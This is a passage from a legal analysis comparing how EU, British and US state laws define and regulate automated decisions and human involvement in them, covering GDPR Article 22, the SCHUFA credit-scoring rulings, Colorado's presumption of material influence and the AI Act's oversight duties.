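### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

While the AP was completing its case, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22, on which the case was based. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital law published in November 2025. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. The three grounds would stay.

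That change from "forbidden unless" to "allowed only if" would leave the same decisions permitted, because the Court of Justice has held that Article 22 is already a prohibition with three exceptions. The wording could still influence judges in doubtful cases, since courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly.

The change to the contract ground is more substantial. Under the Working Party's guidelines, an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if the organisation could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. A loan officer is often such a method. According to the guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist, but a small lender with 200 applications a month and two idle loan officers would struggle to argue the same. Under the Commission's version it would not have to, because a human's ability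 to take the decision would no longer rule out automating it. The proposal's explanatory text says controllers should choose the less intrusive of equally effective *automated* solutions, so the lender would have to compare programs with each other but not with its loan officers.

PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under this text. That may be true of the contract ground, since Uber could have argued that it needed automatic suspensions to run its contracts with drivers. It would still have had to show that the suspensions were necessary in some sense and give drivers a way to reach a person. The finding that Uber told drivers too little would not change.

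The Commission can only propose legislation. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament must each settle a position and then agree on a common text. The Council's first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), went to national delegations on 20 February. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed it in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because several changes to the core of the GDPR, including those to "the architecture of Article 22", appeared to be gone.

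Three months later, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft of 21 May, returned to the subject in a reworded explanatory paragraph on Article 22. The paragraph first restates that people have a *right* not to be subject to solely automated decisions, restoring the language that the Commission had wanted to replace. It then repeats the Commission's point that a controller may automate a decision even though a human could take it. This suggests that the governments had moved towards keeping the form of the article while loosening the contract ground, although explanatory paragraphs guide the reading of a law and do not create rules.

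EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes how the position would treat the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22. Talks between the institutions cannot start until Parliament has its own position. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart. The 2016 wording of Article 22 remains the law until Parliament and the governments agree.

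### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR with four new articles.

| | EU, Article 22 | Commission's proposal of 2025 | Britain, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions using ordinary data | Forbidden unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Same three grounds, but the contract ground applies even if a human could decide | Allowed on almost any lawful basis, with safeguards |
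| Solely automated decisions using sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Unchanged | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest plus a contract or legal ground |
| Human involvement that takes a decision outside the rule | No definition in the article; guidelines and courts supply one | No definition | "Meaningful human involvement" |

Article 22A puts into statute a test that the EU left to guidelines. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If a British bank employed the two clerks who confirm 4,000 refusals a day, its decisions would therefore still count as solely automated, without stretching the word "solely". The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Meaningful involvement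 will be harder to show for an officer who sees only a score and an amber label than for one who also has the payslips.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, had already set out much of the detail in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the old article. It expects reviewers to have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation, look at all the available input data and take other factors into account. As in the Amsterdam judgments, the organisation has to be able to show that this review took place. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated.

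The larger change is to the rules for decisions that count as solely automated. A British bank no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to refuse the woman by software alone, if it uses no sensitive data. It can rely on its "legitimate interests", a general ground that requires it to weigh its interests against hers. It cannot rely on the Act's new category of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime or responding to emergencies, which organisations may pursue without this weighing.

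Under Article 22C, the bank must still give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards resemble the EU's minimum ones, but in Britain they are now the main protection. If a ride-hailing company's software suspended a driver in Birmingham today, the company could defend the suspension even if nobody had looked at it first, which was the AP's complaint against Uber. The company would need a lawful basis, and would have to tell the driver and offer these safeguards afterwards.

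The British approach also weakens the incentive to hire people just so that a decision doesn't count as fully automated. A bank that admits to full automation must now provide the safeguards, but it no longer has to meet one of the three grounds that EU law requires. The incentive remains for decisions that use sensitive data. An insurer that uses medical records still faces a ban with narrow exceptions, and can still avoid the ban by showing that a person was meaningfully involved.

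Article 22D lets ministers change where that boundary lies by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. They could declare, for example, that review by someone who sees only a score always counts, or that it never does.

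## How American state laws measure reliance on a machine

European law distinguishes decisions based "solely" on automated processing from all others. Several American rules depend instead on how heavily the decision-maker relied on the machine, with thresholds such as "substantially", "primarily" and "materially". These rules can apply to an employer whose recruiter actually reads the applications, if the software's score still counted for enough. The employer usually has to assess how much the score counted, and it has fewer duties if it finds that the score counted for little.

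### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced one of the earliest of these rules, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates beforehand that it uses the tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

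Under the city's rules, an employer meets that threshold if it relies on the output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose an employer hiring a payroll clerk ranks applicants by a total in which the software's score counts for 40%, a work sample for 35% and an interview for 25%. The score has the most weight, so the tool needs an audit. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the tool no longer needs one, although the same software scores the same people and a low score can still keep someone from getting the job. Many employers have no written weights. A recruiter looks at the score and the CV and forms an impression, so the employer decides for itself which mattered more.

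Few employers seem to have concluded that the law applied to them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker would and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer with no report may have no such tool, may have one that it considers below the threshold, or may be ignoring its duties, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

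In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Applicants who get no notice have little reason to suspect that software scored them, so the low number is not surprising. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about automated hiring tools went to the wrong place.

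### California's privacy regulations

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, apply to software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. "Substantially" suggests a matter of degree, but the regulations define it as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, a human reviewer counts as involved only if they:

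- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The regulations apply if a recruiter fails any one of the conditions. A recruiter who doesn't know what a score of 54 means fails the first, one who looks at the score but ignores the work sample fails the second, and one who is only allowed to confirm what the software recommends fails the third.

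A recruiter who meets all three conditions may still follow the score every time, because the regulations set no limit on its weight. An earlier draft came closer to setting one by also covering software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer used as a primary factor. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped that wording in 2025. The final version resembles Britain's "meaningful human involvement" more than New York's comparison of weights, because it depends on what the reviewer does and can do.

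A business that falls under the regulations must tell people in advance that it uses the software and what part, if any, a human plays. It must explain the decision on request and let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. According to Zweifel-Keegan, however, an employer need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The applicant for the payroll job could therefore learn how the software scored him but have no right under these regulations to have a person look at his application.

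### SB 947: "solely" and "primarily"

California's legislature has used different thresholds for discipline and dismissal in SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027 and does not cover hiring. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes its two main duties, which depend on how far an employer relies on an automated system when it disciplines or dismisses someone.

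An employer may not rely *solely* on the system. If it relies *primarily* on the system, it must have a human reviewer corroborate the output with other information. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) lists managers' evaluations, personnel records, examples of the person's work, peer reviews and witness interviews as possible sources. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Afterwards the worker must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. The corroboration and notice duties don't apply if the system was only one influence among several.

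The privacy regulations do not apply to an employer that uses a competent reviewer. Under SB 947, an employer that relies primarily on software must have such a reviewer and must still tell the worker about the software. It could not avoid these duties by hiring two clerks to confirm the software's output, but it might avoid them by arguing that its reliance was less than primary. Legislators had considered ruling out that argument. An analysis of an earlier version of the bill, prepared for the California Legislature, describes a duty to appoint a reviewer whenever an employer used the output "to assist" in a decision. By the middle of 2026 the threshold had risen to primary reliance, the same wording as in SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025.

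An older dispute at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore shows what the Act might change. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the National Labor Relations Board that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon later said that supervisors could override the process. The site employed about 2,500 people and dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in a little over a year.

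SmarterArticles argues that the override Amazon described is close to what SB 947 now requires. That seems to understate the change from a supervisor on the loop, who can override a dismissal, to a reviewer in the loop, who must corroborate it.

A more persuasive objection in the same article is that the reviewer may end up checking the machine against its own numbers. If a worker's personnel file consists mainly of earlier automated warnings about their scanning rate, it will support the latest one. The penalties are also small, at up to $500 per violation, so 300 unlawful dismissals would cost at most $150,000 if each counted as one violation. Workers cannot sue under the Act, which only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce.

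### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has set a much lower threshold. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies when software "materially influences" a decision about matters such as a job, a loan, insurance or public benefits. The software's output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

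The Act excludes clerical uses, as well as tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. Much depends on whether the software also draws its own conclusion. The draft rules issued in August 2026 counted any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference. Under those rules, a summary that listed only an applicant's five years of payroll experience would fall outside the Act, but adding that he seems unreliable could bring the employer within it.

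CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that the threshold in Colorado's Act was significantly lower than California's. It asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the Act when a human retains full authority over the decision. The state's Attorney General, who writes the rules under the Act, adopted a presumption in the other direction.

The reason for having any presumption is that the second condition, that the output affected the outcome, is hard to prove. Suppose the recruiter sees that the applicant scored 54 out of 100, reads his CV and rejects him. She may not know whether she would have rejected him without the score, and he certainly doesn't. Any evidence is in the employer's files, so it makes sense to put the burden of producing it on the employer.

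In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the test for public comment. Both presumed that a score had materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it before or during the decision, and the outcome agreed with it. They differed in what could rebut the presumption:

- **Standard 1** treated a factor as trivial only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. An employer could show, for instance, that the recruiter had recorded her own judgment before the score became available, or had never looked at it.
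- **Standard 2** allowed a factor to count as trivial if other, independent information had played a significantly larger role. The employer would show that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority had reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the outcome.

If the recruiter saw the score first and then interviewed the applicant for an hour, the employer would have a much better chance under Standard 2. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) judged that the second version would make it easier to argue that a tool fell outside the Act, given how companies use these tools today.

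The Attorney General adopted the final text on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. The presumption applies to a rank, score, classification or recommendation that the employer reviews "before or during the decision-making process". Most of the evidence that can rebut it is the same as in Standard 2. The employer can show that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the authority and expertise to do so. The final text adds a new item, that this person "had the time reasonably necessary" for the review. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

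In one hiring example in the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the first name on a ranked list.

The list resembles California's conditions for a human reviewer but adds time. California's regulations contain no such presumption. The time requirement may be the most useful part because it is easy to check. If the employer's records show that its recruiter handled 200 applications in two hours, she spent an average of 36 seconds on each, and the employer will struggle to show that she reviewed them independently.

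The employer must give notice before the software influences a decision, but it can't know until the recruiter has finished whether the review was good enough to rebut the presumption. A cautious employer can post a general notice, which the Act allows, and argue about individual cases later. If the software materially influenced the decision, a rejected applicant is entitled to a description of its role within 30 days and can ask for a fresh human review, which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. If the employer rebuts the presumption, the applicant is entitled to neither under this Act.

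Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, urged the state to narrow the presumption further by bringing it closer to the wording of the Act. He also complained that employers could not base their plans on the Attorney General's assurance that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

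The Act may not currently be enforced. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the Colorado law that this Act replaced, and the US Department of Justice intervened on xAI's side. According to Staney, a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. After that, only the Attorney General could bring a case, and a business would have 60 days to correct a violation.

### One rejection under four rules

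These tests give very different results for the payroll clerk's application. Assume that the recruiter understands the software, sees his score of 54, marks his work sample, interviews him and is free to depart from the total. The total is too low and she rejects him. Assume also that the employer is large enough for California's privacy law to apply. The first column of results uses the employer's original weights, and the second uses the revised ones. In the third, the recruiter looks only at the score. SB 947 does not apply to hiring, so its row assumes that the employer used the same method to dismiss an existing clerk.

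| Rule | Score counts 40%, more than anything else | Score counts 30%, less than anything else | Recruiter uses only the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| California, privacy regulations | Do not apply | Do not apply | Apply, perhaps without an opt-out or appeal |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Presumed to apply; hard to rebut | Presumed to apply; easier to rebut | Applies |
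| California, SB 947 (dismissal) | A reviewer must corroborate the score if reliance is "primary", which is arguable | Probably no duty | Forbidden |

All four rules cover a recruiter who uses only the score, but they differ on whether they cover a careful one. In New York City, the answer depends on the weights the employer chooses, not on the quality of the recruiter's work. Under California's privacy regulations, it depends on the quality of her work instead.

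In Colorado both are likely to count. The employer has good evidence of an independent review, but in the first column its own formula shows that the score mattered more than anything else she looked at, so it would be hard to call the score trivial. The employer has a better case with the revised weights, but 30% is still well above zero, and the outcome may depend on how strictly the Attorney General reads "trivial".

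Under SB 947, the first column is uncertain for another reason. The score has more weight than either of the other criteria, but less than the two combined. The employer therefore needs a reviewer to corroborate the score if "primarily" means "more than any other factor", but not if it means "more than everything else together".

### Decisions that only a doctor may make

Lawmakers can avoid measuring reliance by reserving a decision for a qualified person. California did this for health insurance in SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They have to consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical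 history and individual circumstances.

This duty applies whether the software contributed 5% or 95% of the reasoning. A hiring law on the same model might allow only a manager who knows payroll work to reject the clerk, whatever weight the score had. The Act also bars insurers from using software that bases its output solely on data about groups of patients, so a prediction that most people recover from an operation in ten days can't by itself justify ending one patient's care on the eleventh.

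Such a rule ensures that someone qualified signs the refusal, but not that the signer has considered the claim. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) that software at the insurer Cigna picked out claims that did not match its list of accepted tests and treatments, and that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

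Each of those claims had a licensed doctor in the loop. SB 1120 also requires the doctor to consider the patient's clinical history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But to enforce that requirement, California's regulators would need to know how long the doctors spent on each case and which records they opened, and the insurer holds that information.

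## Which step in a process counts as the decision

Whether a person took part in a decision depends on which step counts as the decision. Earlier steps may settle nearly everyone's result before a person carries out the last one. A recruiter, for example, can have the time, competence and authority to judge every application she opens, yet have no say over most applicants if earlier automated steps have already rejected them.

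### A thousand applicants and one recruiter

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job as a payroll clerk. Software scores and ranks them, sends the top 50 to a recruiter and rejects the other 950, whose applications nobody opens. The recruiter reads all 50 applications carefully, interviews six people and hires one.

| Step | Was a person involved? | Whose result could that person change? |
|---|---|---|
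| Choosing the criteria and the cut-off of 50 | Yes, a manager, before anyone applied | No particular applicant's |
| Scoring and ranking 1,000 applications | No | – |
| Passing on the top 50 | No | – |
| Reading, interviewing and hiring | Yes, the recruiter | The 50 on the shortlist |
| Rejecting the other 950 | No | – |

If the decision is the choice of whom to hire, the recruiter is in the loop, because the employer hires nobody without her involvement. If the decision is the rejection of the woman ranked 400th, humans are out of the loop.

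By reading the shortlist carefully, the recruiter can catch only one kind of mistake. If the software overrates someone, she can find out at the interview. But if it treats a career break as missing experience and so pushes 40 strong candidates below 50th place, she can't tell from the 50 applications she reads. If she also opened 50 of the rejected applications at random, she would find about two of the 40.

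### Binns and Veale on processes with several stages

The standard analysis of this problem in European law is *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021). It distinguishes single-step automated decisions, in which data goes in and a result comes out, from "multi-stage profiling", in which some steps may be manual and others automated. Human involvement in a multi-stage process can vary by stage, as when software ranks job applications and a recruiter then reads them. It can also vary by outcome, as when an insurer's software pays simple claims by itself but sends any claim that might be refused to a member of staff.

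An organisation can therefore have adequate human involvement overall and still automate the result for some people. Suppose officers at a benefits office decide 9,000 of 10,000 claims, and software rejects the other 1,000 as incomplete. An inspector who samples ten claims at random will find, on average, nine that an officer handled properly. No human judged the other 1,000 claims, and the people who made them are unlikely to be a random tenth of claimants, since the software selected them for something they have in common.

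It is also unclear which step in such a process is the decision. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, start from the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's account of the word's ordinary meaning. To decide about someone is to adopt an attitude or stance towards them, which differs from the stages that "prepare, support, complement or head off decision making". On that reading, the ranking prepares the recruiter's decision about the 50. It heads off any decision about the other 950, and it would be odd if they had less protection because nobody made a decision about them.

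Another difficulty is whether an automated step must have harmed someone or only been capable of it. The software could have excluded any of the 1,000 applicants, including the one it ranked third. If potential effects count, Article 22 covers the ranking of every applicant, but if only actual effects count, the employer can't tell whom the article protects until the software has finished.

Binns and Veale's remaining two points concern the steps before the final one. Automation can rule out an outcome so early that no later human input can restore it, as happened to the 950. Even when the outcome is still open, focusing on the final step can distract from earlier ones that matter. Hildebrandt (2022), in a review for the online journal *Jotwell*, considers this last problem perhaps the most significant of the five, because earlier automated steps shape the options that the final decision-maker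 sees. Her example is an estimate of how much a customer is willing to pay, which can inform human decisions about insurance, housing or credit without itself counting as an automated decision.

The ordinary GDPR rules still apply to such an estimate if it involves personal data, so the organisation needs a legal basis and must be open about what it does. But the person affected loses the extra protection of Article 22, including the right to human intervention. A regulator who examined only the recruiter's work would find that the recruiter had judged 50 applications well and had committed no breach.

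The British Home Office used this kind of argument to defend a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applications by risk. According to Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?*, the Home Office maintained that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Officials did decide every application, but the sorting can affect the result if it affects how closely an official examines an application. The courts never ruled on the argument, because the Home Office promised in August 2020, before the hearing, to stop using the tool.

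Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find a clear, fair and consistent reading of Article 22 for many realistic processes. A Dutch court had avoided the question in 2020 when it ruled on SyRI, a government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts that campaigners argued that submitting a "risk report" on someone was already a decision. The court agreed that the report had a significant effect on the person but did not say whether it met the definition in Article 22. Instead, it considered the effect under the right to privacy and found that the law behind SyRI violated that right.

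The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was bolder in its April 2023 judgments on Uber and Ola. According to Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024), the processes the court treated as automated decisions included calculating drivers' "fraud probability scores", assigning rides and setting prices. Eight months later, the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for credit scores.

### The SCHUFA judgment

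SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman called OQ in the judgment applied for a loan, and the lender refused her after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined its method, but it would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

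In 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that it could. It went through the three conditions of Article 22:

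- **Decision:** the GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the term was broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- **Solely automated:** nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling.
- **Significant effect:** the Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

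The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score. The bank would have made the decision, but generally could not explain a score it had bought. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

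Producing such a score is therefore forbidden unless one of the three grounds in Article 22 applies. This holds even if a loan officer at the bank signs each refusal, because SCHUFA has already made the automated decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) draws on the SCHUFA ruling to argue that a company can meet the newer AI Act's requirements for human oversight and still be making an automated decision under Article 22.

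If a bank's loan officer regularly lends to people with low credit scores because of what she finds in their payslips, the bank no longer draws strongly on the score, and producing it may not be a decision under the SCHUFA test. The test therefore makes what counts as a decision in European law a matter of degree, much like the American thresholds of "primarily" and "materially".

The judgment helps most of the rejected applicants for the payroll job. If an outside supplier ranks them and the employer never looks below 50th place, the ranking determines the result for 950 applicants. If the employer runs the software itself, there is no division of work between companies to concern a court, but the 950 have a simpler argument that software alone rejected them. The applicant ranked 45th, whom the recruiter considered and turned down, has a harder case because she would have to show that the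 recruiter drew strongly on the ranking.

### Proving that the score decided

The Court of Justice left national courts to decide case by case whether a score had played a determining role, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. It did not find that banks always follow SCHUFA's scores. In OQ's case, the Wiesbaden court later ruled that SCHUFA had violated her right of access by not explaining the factors and weights behind her 85.96% score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

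Others found it harder to benefit from the judgment, because a rejected customer rarely knows how a bank reached its decision. Several German appeal courts set strict standards of proof. Germany's Federal Court of Justice relaxed them on 21 October 2026, in a case that *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes in detail. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent a man a table of all the scores it had passed on about him in the previous twelve months. In response to enquiries from a single bank, it had put the probability that he would pay at anything from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter contained no explanation.

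The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to explain which criteria had most influenced the man's scores, whether or not they had harmed him. The Federal Court agreed that calculating a score is already a decision, even before SCHUFA sends it to anyone. But it held that a score significantly affects someone only if a third party relies heavily on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Binns and Veale asked whether a potential effect is enough or an actual one is needed, and this holding comes close to requiring an actual one. SCHUFA says that it calculates one of the scores, the "base score", only for the man's own information and passes it to nobody. If that is true, he has no right to have it explained.

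The Federal Court then made reliance much easier to prove. The customer has to show that the agency passed a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed close in time, either from that company or from one affiliated with it. The court will then presume that the decision was largely due to the score unless the agency casts doubt on this. The agency can't do so just by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because the duty doesn't show how much weight they give the score in practice.

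Colorado's Attorney General adopted a comparable presumption four weeks later. The employer who must rebut it holds the evidence, whereas SCHUFA must rebut the German presumption with evidence that is mostly in its customers' files.

If a decision was automated, a list of data types marked from "++" to "–" does not adequately explain it. The agency must explain how it arrived at those ratings, how it weights the types of data against each other, and the reasons for any wide differences between scores. It does not have to disclose a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The Federal Court took these limits from the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025. It also rejected a blanket appeal to trade secrecy, because a court or regulator must weigh the secret against the customer's interests.

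SCHUFA nonetheless formally won its appeal. The Federal Court set aside the orders against it, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that four cases must go back to Dresden for a new hearing. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption, which she calls the "lightning and thunder rule" because one may assume that a score caused a refusal that came soon after it. She objects that people get an explanation only once they have lost the loan or the flat. A couple who want to improve their score before applying for a mortgage cannot use this right to find out what is lowering it.

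A new provision on scoring in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a national law that authorises automated scoring must give people the right to human intervention and the right to challenge the decision. The Wiesbaden court had doubted that the older German provision was adequate, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production. Colorado's Act largely avoids having to locate the decision, because it covers any score or ranking that materially influences the outcome, whichever step produced it.

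### When a supplier's duties depend on its customers

Suppose SCHUFA sells the same score of 85.96% to two lenders. The first automatically refuses every applicant who scores below 90%. At the second, a loan officer considers the score along with payslips, savings and the applicant's explanation of an old debt. Producing the score counts as a decision in the first case but probably not in the second, although SCHUFA did the same thing in both.

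Genicot (2023), in *To Score Is to Decide*, finds this difficult to apply. Some of the GDPR's duties to inform people arise before an agency processes their data, when it can't yet know whether a lender, landlord, employer or insurer will buy the score, or how they will use it. If no legal ground permits it, SCHUFA's calculation may be unlawful because of a threshold that a bank chose.

The Court of Justice reasoned that only the agency can explain the score, which is a partial reply. That justifies giving the agency duties, but it doesn't explain why they should vary with the customer. Genicot suggests that the law could treat all credit scores as decisions. This would also meet Hubrig's complaint. Genicot points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them to consumers for a reasonable fee, however the scores are later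 used. But that provision is a duty to disclose, whereas Article 22 also forbids the decision unless there is a ground for it. A ban is harder to justify for a score that may never affect anyone.

Not every software output can count as a "decision". Davis and Schwemer, writing before the judgment, favoured a broad reading that includes recommendations leading to a particular result for someone. They acknowledged that this could make the word "solely" redundant, because almost any human decision that used software would contain an automated one. They imagine a search tool, LEGALESE, that finds similar past cases for an official deciding on a welfare benefit. If it returns ten refusals and the official refuses the claim, the search may have changed the outcome. Yet it would be strange to say that a search engine had decided the claim when the official read the ten cases and found them relevant.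 A rule that treated every output as a decision could not distinguish this official from one who simply followed the results, but the SCHUFA test can, because it depends on how strongly the official relied on them.

A supplier can also do more than the objection implies. Unlike applicants, it can ask customers how they use its scores, and it can use its contracts to require them to keep records or forbid automatic cut-offs. The German presumption gives SCHUFA a reason to do so, because it will struggle to rebut a claim without its customers' records. A cautious supplier can deal with the remaining uncertainty about the future by preparing explanations for everyone.

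### Recommending a target and selecting one

Weapons policy has the same difficulty locating the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that can perform the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Software could do all of that and recommend a strike without meeting the definition if an officer had to approve the attack. The Pentagon's directive similarly lets a semi-autonomous weapon point out possible targets and rank them by priority, as long as an operator keeps control over the selection.

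Suppose software ranks 1,000 buildings by how likely they are to be military sites, and an officer reviews the top 50 and approves strikes on 20. This resembles the hiring process, except that the officer sees every building before anyone attacks it, while the recruiter never sees the people whom the ranking hurts. An officer with independent intelligence and enough time could therefore catch a school that the software had mistaken for a barracks. If the officer has only the ranking and a few seconds, the software has in effect selected the target. Its recommendation would then count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, but the weapon is still not autonomous under the Red Cross's definition, because a person approved the strike.

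## Rules that require supervision or later review by a person

Under Article 22 of the GDPR and the American state laws, legal consequences depend on how much a person contributed to a decision. Other rules require an organisation to have someone supervise the system while it runs, or review its decisions when people complain. Neither duty requires a person to take part in every decision.

Suppose a bank's software refuses 4,000 loans a day. If the law required a person to take part in each refusal, the bank would need 4,000 human decisions a day, and applicants would get no answer until someone reached their file. Under a duty to supervise, the bank needs someone who can watch and step in. That person may open 400 files or none, and any refusal they don't stop takes effect. Under a duty to review decisions later, all 4,000 refusals take effect, and a person reviews only those that applicants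 challenge. If 2% of applicants challenge their refusals, the bank must review 80 cases a day.

A bank would breach a duty to have a person take part in decisions if its software sent a single refusal on its own. But it could still meet a duty to supervise if the supervisor missed a wrong refusal, provided that the supervisor had the training, tools and power to stop it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

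The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring and policing, and AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the current text, which requires the provider (here the company that developed the bank's scoring software) to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (here the bank) to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

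The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

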